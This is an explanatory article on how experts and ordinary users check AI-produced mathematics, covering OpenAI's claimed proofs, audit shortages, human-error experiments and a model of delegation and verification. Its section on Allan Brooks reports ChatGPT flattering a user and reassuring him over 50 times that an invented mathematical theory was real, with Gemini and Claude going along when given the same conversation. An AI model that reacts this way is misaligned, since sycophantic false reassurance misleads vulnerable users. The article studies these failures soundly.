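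The people who checked the unit distance proof also got new mathematics out of it. The explicit exponent in the nine authors' version exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five follow-up papers.

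### Connes's rigidity conjecture

The second result was one of the ten that OpenAI published on 1 August. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build a structure called a von Neumann algebra from each group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured in 1982 that this never happens to a group that meets two conditions:

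- **ICC (infinite conjugacy classes).** The conjugates of an operation g are the results of doing some operation h, then g, then undoing h. Every operation must have infinitely many conjugates, except the one that does nothing.
- **Kazhdan's property (T).** This is a technical form of rigidity.

OpenAI announced an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. The two groups in its basic pair differ in roughly the way that adding two-digit binary numbers without carrying differs from adding them with carrying. Without carrying, any number added to itself gives 00. If you carry and drop the overflow, 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. The algebra does not record that kind of addition, so it is the same for both groups.

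A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. One objection concerned central operations, which give the same result whether you do them before or after any other operation. A central operation's only conjugate is itself, so an ICC group cannot contain one other than the operation that does nothing. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled without errors.

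If the kernel works, both sets of theorems are true, so they must concern different groups or use different definitions. Kallel and El Louadi found that OpenAI's formal statement includes the standard ICC condition, so the groups in OpenAI's code are ICC, and Nielsen was probably describing other groups. The groups in the code could still refute the conjecture even if OpenAI's paper had misdescribed them. The remaining doubt is about property (T) and the algebra, because OpenAI's statement gives new definitions of both, and only a specialist can compare these with the usual ones.

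The argument soon moved away from mathematics. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique's text looked machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people decided which side was right by asking language models. After four weeks, as far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no qualified specialist had publicly read the 223-line statement and explained what it means. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, had nevertheless added the result by late August.

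The conjecture is false in any case, because *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample, a pair of groups found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and checked the argument personally. However, one pair does not establish OpenAI's stronger claim that there is an infinite family. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026) was still passing on the critique's claim that "the conjecture remains open". By early December that was clearly wrong, but the narrower dispute about OpenAI's own formal statement seems to have faded without a specialist publicly settling it.

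Kallel and El Louadi think the two episodes went differently for structural reasons. Experts who read the proof in May learned a new technique, whereas an expert who reads a formal statement only to confirm its meaning learns much less, so fewer will volunteer. This is plausible, but OpenAI also asked suitable experts to look at the May result before announcing it, while its records for the August results list only review by AI. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. If OpenAI's handling matters most, companies could fix much of the problem by recruiting reviewers earlier.

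### The arithmetic of claims and audits

Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage with two upper limits:

- The number of new claims per year is at most the budget divided by the cost of producing one claim.
- The number of audits per year is at most the hours experts have available divided by the hours one audit takes.

AI makes it easier to produce mathematical claims, but some argue that nothing comparable increases the number of experts or makes it easier for them to check that a formal statement matches the original question.

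They and the programmer Willison (2026) put the cost of each August result at under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI's wording reads more naturally as about 2,000 dollars for all ten, or 200 dollars each. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

Suppose a company spends 1 million dollars a year on one field. Twenty people in that field can do audits, and each gives 50 hours a year, which makes 1,000 hours. If an audit takes 40 hours, they can do 25 a year. These figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter:

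| Cost of AI work | Claims a year | Audits a year | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dollars per claim | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 dollars per claim | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 dollars per attempt, one in ten succeeds | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The limits depend heavily on the failure rate. In October OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had tried, or roughly one in eleven, so the third row may be closer to reality than the first. The limits are also maximums rather than forecasts, since no field has 5,000 open problems that a company would want to solve every year. But as AI gets cheaper and fails less often, the share of claims that experts can audit falls unless audits get faster.

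### A human audit of the August results

People have examined all ten August results to some extent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 assessments that they and other reviewers had written by 27 August. Three results, including the one on Connes's conjecture, had only one assessment each, and the other seven had two or three.

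Further checking has not confirmed a serious error in any of the main results assessed. According to the Connes assessment, the main construction is sound. But the reviewers did not work through everything. One recalculated an important constant in the sphere-packing result and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the proof.

The biggest reservation concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because some passages were too compressed to verify independently. Neither found a mistake. Since a formal proof exists, their disagreement is mostly about whether people can follow the published argument.

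Later research supports some of the results. One of the ten is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a regular n-dimensional grid nearest a given target. OpenAI's result is that even finding a grid point within n^(1/400) times the shortest distance is hard. A follow-up paper raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). When n is 100 million, n^(1/400) is about 1.05 and n^(1/8) is 10. Any point within 1.05 times the shortest distance is also within 10 times, so if getting within 10 times is hard, getting within 1.05 times must be too. If the follow-up is correct and both papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's result is therefore also correct.

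The reviewers made at least one mistake. In an early audit, the Sienickis objected to a step in OpenAI's proof about games that two players play many times at once. The step assumes that the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is above some threshold. OpenAI's formula marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to be about winning. The objection made sense for the altered formula, which had a counterexample. The Sienickis withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

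Their overall verdict is useful, but they are not outsiders: they organised the project and contributed to the reviews they assess. They also warn against counting the 18 documents as 18 independent reviewers. For some of the documents, they could not establish how much of the work AI had done.

### The October release

The audit of ten results took weeks and was still incomplete when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

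Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind to check.

By 8 October OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the papers, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). It had also revised more than a dozen papers and removed three because of a sign error. The share with a properly checked main theorem is probably smaller, because Xena counted 290 formalised theorems, of which about 38 were not the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250, or roughly a third of the papers.

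Nobody seems to have counted how many of the papers a specialist has read closely. Experts have worked through the most prominent proof, that of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little to misread. For the release as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

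Auditing all 372 results would take 14,880 hours at 40 hours each. The 7,200 people who signed the Fields medallists' statement could do this work in about two hours each if they all had the right expertise. So mathematicians collectively have enough time for an occasional release of this size. But number theorists can't easily replace experts on von Neumann algebras, and some fields have very few experts.

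On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere and back can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. Faisal's *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that no independent topologist had commented a day after the release. Faisal also says that nobody had run the formal proof, but the build report that GeekRadar cites contradicts this.

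### Reasons the shortage may ease

More mathematicians are learning to read formal proofs. Kallel and El Louadi concede that their number is growing over decades, but say their argument is about the transition. Formal proofs can also reduce what specialists have to read. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes AI software that formalised the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 14,831 lines of Lean. The proof assumes only two earlier theorems, and the team compared both with their published sources by hand. A number theorist who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can rely on it to check the rest of the argument. An independent formal proof of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

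AI can also help referees. It found mistakes in formal statements that Browning and colleagues had already reviewed, and it helped people find problems in the 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis within hours. If AI cut an audit from 40 hours to 4, the 20 experts in the example could audit 250 claims a year, which is half of the 500 in the first row of the table and far more than the 50 in the third. Kallel and El Louadi are right that audits will always take some effort, but for experts to keep up, that effort only has to fall about as fast as the effort of producing a claim.

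However, AI also makes it easy to produce objections, which take up experts' time as well. The critique of the Connes result looked machine-written, and people spent weeks on it. Melanie Matchett Wood, who co-wrote the unit distance paper with eight others, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

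Perhaps most results need no audit, because nobody will rely on them. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "none". The hypothesis removes chance from some algorithms, such as tests for prime numbers, but the versions that use chance are already fast. An error in a result like this would do little harm outside mathematics. Experts could audit a result only when someone wants to use it, so the number of audits would depend on how many results people use rather than how many AI produces.

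Delays in checking are riskier when AI builds on its own results. One of the October papers settles whether any algorithm can determine if each polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. As such chains get longer, an unnoticed mistake can affect more results. A formal proof of the whole chain would remove much of this risk, and experts would then need to check only the final statement and its definitions.

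## How well people spot errors in fluent mathematical answers

Most AI mathematics never reaches an expert. The answer to a homework question or a loan calculation goes straight to the person who asked for it, and if that person misses an error, probably nobody else will look for one. Researchers have tested how well people spot these errors, mostly with students and paid volunteers. In most experiments, participants accepted the majority of wrong answers, including some they could have caught with a few seconds of arithmetic.

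### The smell of an argument

Mathematicians usually form an opinion of a proof before checking its steps, based on what Klowden and Tao call its "smell". A convincing argument makes clear where the difficulty lies and which part of the proof overcomes it. Authors who lack the intuition to get a proof right tend to leave superficial faults as well, so an experienced reader becomes suspicious early. The smell also gives some indication of how much an error matters, because a proof with a clear strategy can often survive a misplaced sign.

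This works much less well for text written by AI. Language models learn to produce output that resembles correct human work as closely as possible, so the notation, layout and confident tone stay the same when the reasoning fails. Klowden and Tao mention arguments that looked flawless but contained the false claim that all odd numbers are prime. The leading models now seldom make such crude mistakes, so the remaining errors are harder to notice.

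Many students also rely on impressions to spot errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognise false output from a language model. Slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments described an impression, for example that the answer made no sense or explained something simple at great length. The rest described verification, but 30% of those involved going back to the same model, for instance to ask how confident it was. Several students pointed out that the model's confident tone could mislead users. Because the survey relies on students' own accounts, it can't show how often these methods work.

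### Proof checking before chatbots

People were not especially good at checking mathematical arguments before AI either. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Annie and John Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduate mathematics students four arguments that other students had written. Each was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3, but only one did. The students' first judgements were right 46% of the time, about what guessing would give. By the end of the interviews, after they had gone over the arguments again, 81% of their judgements were right.

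One of the faulty arguments went roughly like this. Write n as 3m. Then n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3. The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it should prove. It shows only that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². The same reasoning would also prove that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not.

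The Seldens concluded that students tend to check surface features of an argument, such as the algebra, and may not ask whether the argument proves the theorem. Eight students are too few to estimate how common this is. But the students improved during the interviews, which suggests that they could have done better from the start if something had made them read more carefully.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians while they judged short arguments. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, as a reader would to work out why one line follows from the previous one. Yet the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid,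 even when it was only a few lines long.

Even without AI, a reader of mathematics has to supply much of the reasoning that connects the lines. When a chatbot's answer reads smoothly, people have little reason to make that effort.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when a chatbot gives them a tempting wrong answer. They used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat 1.10 dollars and the total 1.20 dollars.

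In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as much as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People who could consult the model did so on just over half of the problems.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. With the chatbot available, people got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, a large difference by convention (Cohen's h = 0.81). People who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so whether an answer was correct made surprisingly little difference to whether they followed it. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

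Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is the most worrying part, because it means that some people gave a wrong answer to a problem they would have solved alone.

Another experiment tested whether people do better when they have a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the others, and followed slightly more of its correct answers. So people can tell good answers from bad ones better than they usually do, but even this group followed most of the wrong answers. The payment and the feedback came together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The feedback also showed participants that the chatbot was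 unreliable, a warning that someone asking a chatbot about a mortgage usually doesn't get.

People were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers if they trusted AI more or did worse on a two-minute reasoning test.

GPT-4o gave wrong answers in this study because Shaw and Nave told it to, and current models solve problems like these easily. The results show how people behave when an answer is wrong, but don't measure how often that happens. They also don't establish that participants were foolish. Overtrust means relying on an answer more than is justified by its reliability or by one's own check of it. Participants who knew chatbots from daily life had good reason to expect correct answers to short puzzles, and nobody had told them that this one would be wrong half the time. However, adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes so little effort that skipping this check is hard to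 justify, even with a fairly reliable chatbot.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, but people who are unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, nearly always got them wrong.

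In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In a repeat with other participants, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on screen whether or not people wanted it, much like the AI summaries in search engines, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

Access to AI also made people's answers worse. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payments was about 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for those with AI.

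Small payments helped a little. When people in the last experiment earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 7% of the time, compared with 1% without payments, and got 14% right, compared with 7%. People who faced the same payments but had no AI declined 39% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that the questions had been picked because the tool got them wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. For someone who expects a chatbot to know about films, confidence of 76 out of 100 is not absurd. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much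 when the AI is usually right.

It is also uncertain how far this carries over to mathematics. People who can't remember a uniform have nothing to compare the AI's answer with, but people can check many mathematical answers by substituting them back into the question, as with the shop owner's 72 dollars. This helps only those who think of doing it, though, and a plausible number may make people feel that they don't need to check.

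### Students who knew there were errors

A harder test of ability is to tell people that an answer is wrong and ask them to find the mistakes. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, did this in spring 2025 with a power engineering class of 30 at Georgia Tech. Most students who take the course are final-year undergraduates or first-year graduate students. The class received a problem and an answer from ChatGPT o1 that contained three errors.

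In the problem, an electrical load draws 50 watts of useful power. It also exchanges reactive power with the source. This power flows back and forth without doing work, and its amount varies between −36 and 60 units. Using a coil that is always connected and a capacitor that can be switched in and out, an engineer can cancel the reactive power completely at two values, one for each switch setting. At any other amount, the reactive power left over is the difference between that amount and the value the current setting cancels, so the engineer uses the setting with the nearer value. The task is to choose the two values so that the largest leftover is as small as possible.

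ChatGPT chose the two ends of the range, −36 and 60, which leaves the midpoint, 12, 48 units from both. This choice sounds sensible because it deals with the extremes, but the best choice is −12 and 36, because every value in the range is within 24 units of one of them. The power factor, which is 1 when no reactive power remains, would drop to 0.72 at worst in ChatGPT's design and to 0.90 in the best one.

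ChatGPT's arithmetic was mostly right once it had made this choice. Its second error was to give a range for the remaining reactive power that did not match its own strategy. Its third was to claim that no better result was possible with these components, which might well discourage a reader from looking for one.

Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one, and seven (23%) found none. They were near the end of their training, were working on a problem in their own specialty, and knew they were looking for mistakes. One of them had solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, arrived at the same wrong solution, and did not know how to go on. An independent attempt is normally a good check, but it fails if people and models are prone to the same mistake.

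In autumn 2023, Talkington and Molzahn had given students a similar task, using a GPT-4 answer with nearly a dozen significant errors. In one place, GPT-4 gave 2,500 ohms where its own formula gives 2.5. Of the 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. The classes and problems differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the mistakes a better model still makes can be harder to see. The next model, o3, came out as the 2025 course ended. It got both problems essentially right but still had trouble setting up another type of problem from the course.

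### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

Students who use a chatbot to learn a subject are in a more difficult position, because they don't yet know what a correct answer looks like. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the internet. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

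On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Scores on the practice problems suggest that most learners did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed them without reporting them. Learners who met errors got between 25% and 30% of the problems right, compared with between 60% and 66% for a comparison group whose chatbot made no errors.

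Interviews and surveys helped explain why. Some learners checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew, which is a reasonable rule for an expert but of little use to a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because it was so articulate. Learners with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more errors. Practice scores fell more among women and among people who knew less about statistics at the start. People with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors.

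Changing how a chatbot writes can help somewhat. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners noticed more logical errors when answers were shorter, though they did not consult other sources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. This is not surprising, since learners can't use a warning that appears on every answer to decide which answers to check.

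### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and used errors that someone had already chosen or identified. In ordinary use, a conversation can last for weeks, and the user's own ideas become part of it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times documented such a case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), using the full transcript.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, had no training in mathematics and no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He made a vague remark about how mathematics describes the world, and ChatGPT praised it as insightful. Over the next three weeks, Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation. ChatGPT convinced him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics, which they called chronoarithmics,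 and that it could break the encryption protecting much of the internet. Brooks tried to warn government security agencies.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. He could not judge the mathematics himself, so his checks depended on the system he was trying to check. Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, noticed that ChatGPT kept mixing the technical meanings of mathematical terms with their everyday ones. Brooks took this for expertise, though a mathematician would have been suspicious at once.

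The episode ended when Brooks described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. Asking a second chatbot is not always enough, however. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue the original conversation, both went along with the story. It probably helped that Brooks had given Gemini a fresh summary, without the preceding weeks of mutual encouragement.

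Brooks's case shows that asking for checks is not enough without an independent way to carry them out. One case can't show how often such cases occur, and most people who use a chatbot for mathematics ask much more ordinary questions. Brooks was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's standard model.

### Correct answers that people reject

People can also trust AI too little. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students asked ChatGPT-4 about quiz problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. Students ignored correct, relevant advice and then got the problem wrong in 46 conversations (14.6%). They followed wrong advice and got the problem wrong in only 13 (4.1%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that these students did not rely on AI too much.

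That conclusion doesn't account for how rarely the advice was wrong. It was correct and relevant in 212 conversations and wrong in 56, so the students had almost four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. Relative to those chances, the two mistakes were about equally common, at 22% (46 of 212) and 23% (13 of 56). Students were sceptical but barely able to tell good advice from bad. They followed 62% of the correct and relevant advice and 54% of the wrong advice.

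These figures are approximate because a language model assigned most of the labels. Its labels had matched those of human experts more than 85% of the time on a test sample. The study also dates from autumn 2023, when many students had hardly used ChatGPT.

In another 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still got the problem wrong. One student asked how entropy relates to heat, and ChatGPT correctly said to divide the heat by the temperature. The student divided by 20, apparently the temperature in degrees Celsius, but the formula requires kelvins, so the divisor should have been 293. A more accurate chatbot would not have prevented this mistake, which the student could have avoided by understanding the formula.

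Shaw and Nave also found that people rejected correct answers. In an experiment with 485 participants, when those without a time limit chose to consult the chatbot, they followed 80.3% of its correct answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones.

### How much trust is warranted

Following a chatbot without checking can still be better than working alone. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with access to AI got 71.0% of the problems right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so they averaged about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, and with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time they would get about 69% of the problems right.

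Error rates have also fallen a great deal. In a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, reported by KQED, ChatGPT got 25% of basic high-school algebra problems wrong, 47% of intermediate ones and 29% of statistics problems. They then asked the same question repeatedly and compared the answers, which cut the error rate to zero in basic algebra and 2% in intermediate algebra, but only to 13% in statistics. Comparing answers works well when the mistakes vary between attempts, but it can miss a mistake the model makes nearly every time, because the wrong answers agree.

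Models that solve almost all of FrontierMath's research-level problems presumably make few mistakes in school algebra, at least if the question is clear. But *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a task that many teachers would like to hand over, giving feedback on students' exam answers. It still found errors in about 7% of the feedback that a language model wrote on answers to 38 statistics tasks. In 30 cases, for example, the model assumed the wrong scale for a variable in a regression. This is easy to miss because a sentence about the effect of one extra euro reads just as well as one about the effect of one extra cent.

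Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 7 of them wrong, and the user notices 15% of the errors, as the learners with the statistics tutor did. About 6 errors remain. If the chatbot made only one error in 100 answers, at most one would remain, even if the user checked nothing. A more reliable model therefore probably helps the average user more than greater vigilance would, and people who check less as models improve may be acting reasonably.

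The average error rate, however, combines different rates for correct and incorrect answers. In the statistics exams, about 3% of the feedback on correct answers contained an error, compared with about 11% of the feedback on incorrect ones. The students who most needed an accurate explanation were therefore about four times as likely to get a faulty one, and because they had just got the question wrong, they were probably also the least likely to notice.

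## Why small differences in checking ability can grow into a large split

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the answer. In this model, the gap between good and poor checkers can grow even if everyone acts sensibly and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. People may therefore accept wrong answers they could have caught without being careless.

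### The model

The worker either does the task by hand or delegates it to the AI. After delegating, the worker can check the AI's answer, and redoes the task by hand if the check reveals an error. The table lists the quantities involved and simplifies some of the paper's symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | share of tasks the worker delegates | chosen by the worker, 0 to 1 |
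| s | effort the worker puts into checking | chosen by the worker, 0 to 1 |
| α | ability to check | 0.1 or 1 |
| β | efficiency at doing the task by hand | 0.5 |
| w | chance that the worker succeeds unaided | 0.75 |
| a | chance that the AI succeeds | 0.65 |
| C | cost of doing the task by hand, 5(1 − β) | 2.5 |
| V | what success rather than failure is worth to the worker | 14 |
| φ | chance of noticing an AI error, 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) | depends on α and s |

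V is 14 because a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6. The AI itself costs nothing to use. Three formulas follow:

- Success = (1 − d)w + d[a + (1 − a)φw]
- Cost = (1 − d)C + d[s + (1 − a)φC]
- Net benefit of checking = (1 − a)(Vw − C)φ − s

A delegated task succeeds if the AI is right, or if the AI is wrong but the worker notices and then gets the task right by hand. Noticing an error is worth Vw − C, because the second attempt succeeds with probability w and costs C. The worker chooses d and s to best balance success against cost.

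### Two workers who used to be equal

Take two workers with the values in the table, a weak checker with α = 0.1 and a strong checker with α = 1. Without AI, both succeed 75% of the time, and their ability to check makes no difference because there is nothing to check.

With AI, both save 2.5 in effort by delegating. Even if they check nothing, this is more than the 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 they lose from the lower success rate, so both delegate everything.

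A small initial effort raises φ by 2α times that effort. Since (1 − a)(Vw − C) = 0.35 × (10.5 − 2.5) = 2.8, checking is worthwhile only if 2α × 2.8 is more than 1, so α must be above about 0.18. The weak checker's α is below this, so the weak checker accepts every answer and succeeds 65% of the time.

For the strong checker, the best effort is s = (√(2α × 2.8) − 1)/(2α), or about 0.68. At that effort, the checker catches 58% of the AI's errors. The success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 0.80.

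AI has therefore widened the difference from zero to 15 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also score workers from the employer's point of view. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 0.3 of the worker's costs. By hand, both workers score 6.75, just above the paper's minimum of 6.4. With AI, the strong checker rises to about 8.5 and the weak checker drops to 4.9, so the employer would now find only the strong checker acceptable.

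Neither worker is lazy or biased. The weak checker would gain too little from checking to justify the effort. That worker is also better off than before, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. Overtrust makes things worse, but the split doesn't depend on it. If workers believed that the AI succeeded 70% of the time instead of 65%, they would need an α of about 0.21 before they checked.

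### Where behaviour changes abruptly

With β = 0.5, nothing jumps as checking ability increases. Effort rises from zero once α passes 0.18. A worker with α = 0.3 succeeds 71% of the time, and α must reach about 0.47 to match the 75% that both workers achieved by hand.

Delegation changes abruptly. Success and effort both change in proportion to d, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. For a worker who doesn't check, delegation reduces the value of success by 1.4 and saves 5(1 − β) in effort, which are equal at β = 0.72. A weak checker with β = 0.73 does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while one with β = 0.71 delegates everything and succeeds 65% of the time.

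Workers with β above 0.72 delegate only if they can check well enough. At β = 0.8, they switch to delegating when α reaches about 0.35, and their checking effort jumps from 0 to 0.75, but their success rate only falls from 75% to 74%. So the way people work can change suddenly without a sudden change in their results. The jump in delegation becomes gradual if delegating more of the work gets increasingly awkward, which Huang and colleagues model by adding a penalty proportional to d².

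### When the AI gets better

Raising the AI's success rate to 95% leaves far fewer errors to find. The factor 0.35 in the calculation becomes 0.05, so 2.8 becomes 0.4, and checking is worthwhile only if α is above 1.25, so neither worker checks. Both succeed 95% of the time, and the errors in the other 5% of answers go unnoticed. If the strong checker kept the earlier effort of 0.68, that worker's success rate would rise to about 97%, but the effort would outweigh the benefit.

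The figures for some values in between, with β still at 0.5, show the split closing:

| AI's success rate | α needed for checking to pay | Weak checker's success | Strong checker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

As an AI improves, it can temporarily make some people's results worse. A weak checker with β = 0.8 works by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for that worker, whose success rate then drops from 75% to 70%.

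In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search and reaches a similar result. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Checking saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks each answer just long enough that about 0.85% of answers still contain an error. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, checking time drops from about 12 minutes to 4, and the finished work is no more accurate.

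For someone else who needs 20 minutes on average to find an error, the same formula gives a break-even rate of 3.4%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, this person spends almost 22 minutes checking and still lets through four times as many errors as the faster checker. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, neither person checks, so their results are the same.

### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose their default values to illustrate the mechanism, so the 15-point gap is not a forecast. They also fitted the model to data from one clinician in a larger study, who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Of the 38 cases they kept, the clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone 14, and the clinician with AI 15.

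That pattern fits someone who relies on AI and checks too little, but a difference of two cases is too small to prove it. The study design also determined when the clinician saw the AI's answer, so the data can't show whether people delegate as the model predicts. The fitted model predicts that this clinician would have chosen to work alone. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect the model to data and don't claim that it confirms the model.

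The model also assumes that checkers never reject a correct answer, and Huang and colleagues left out the few cases where a clinician had done so. It holds the ability to check fixed too, so it cannot show whether using AI erodes that ability.

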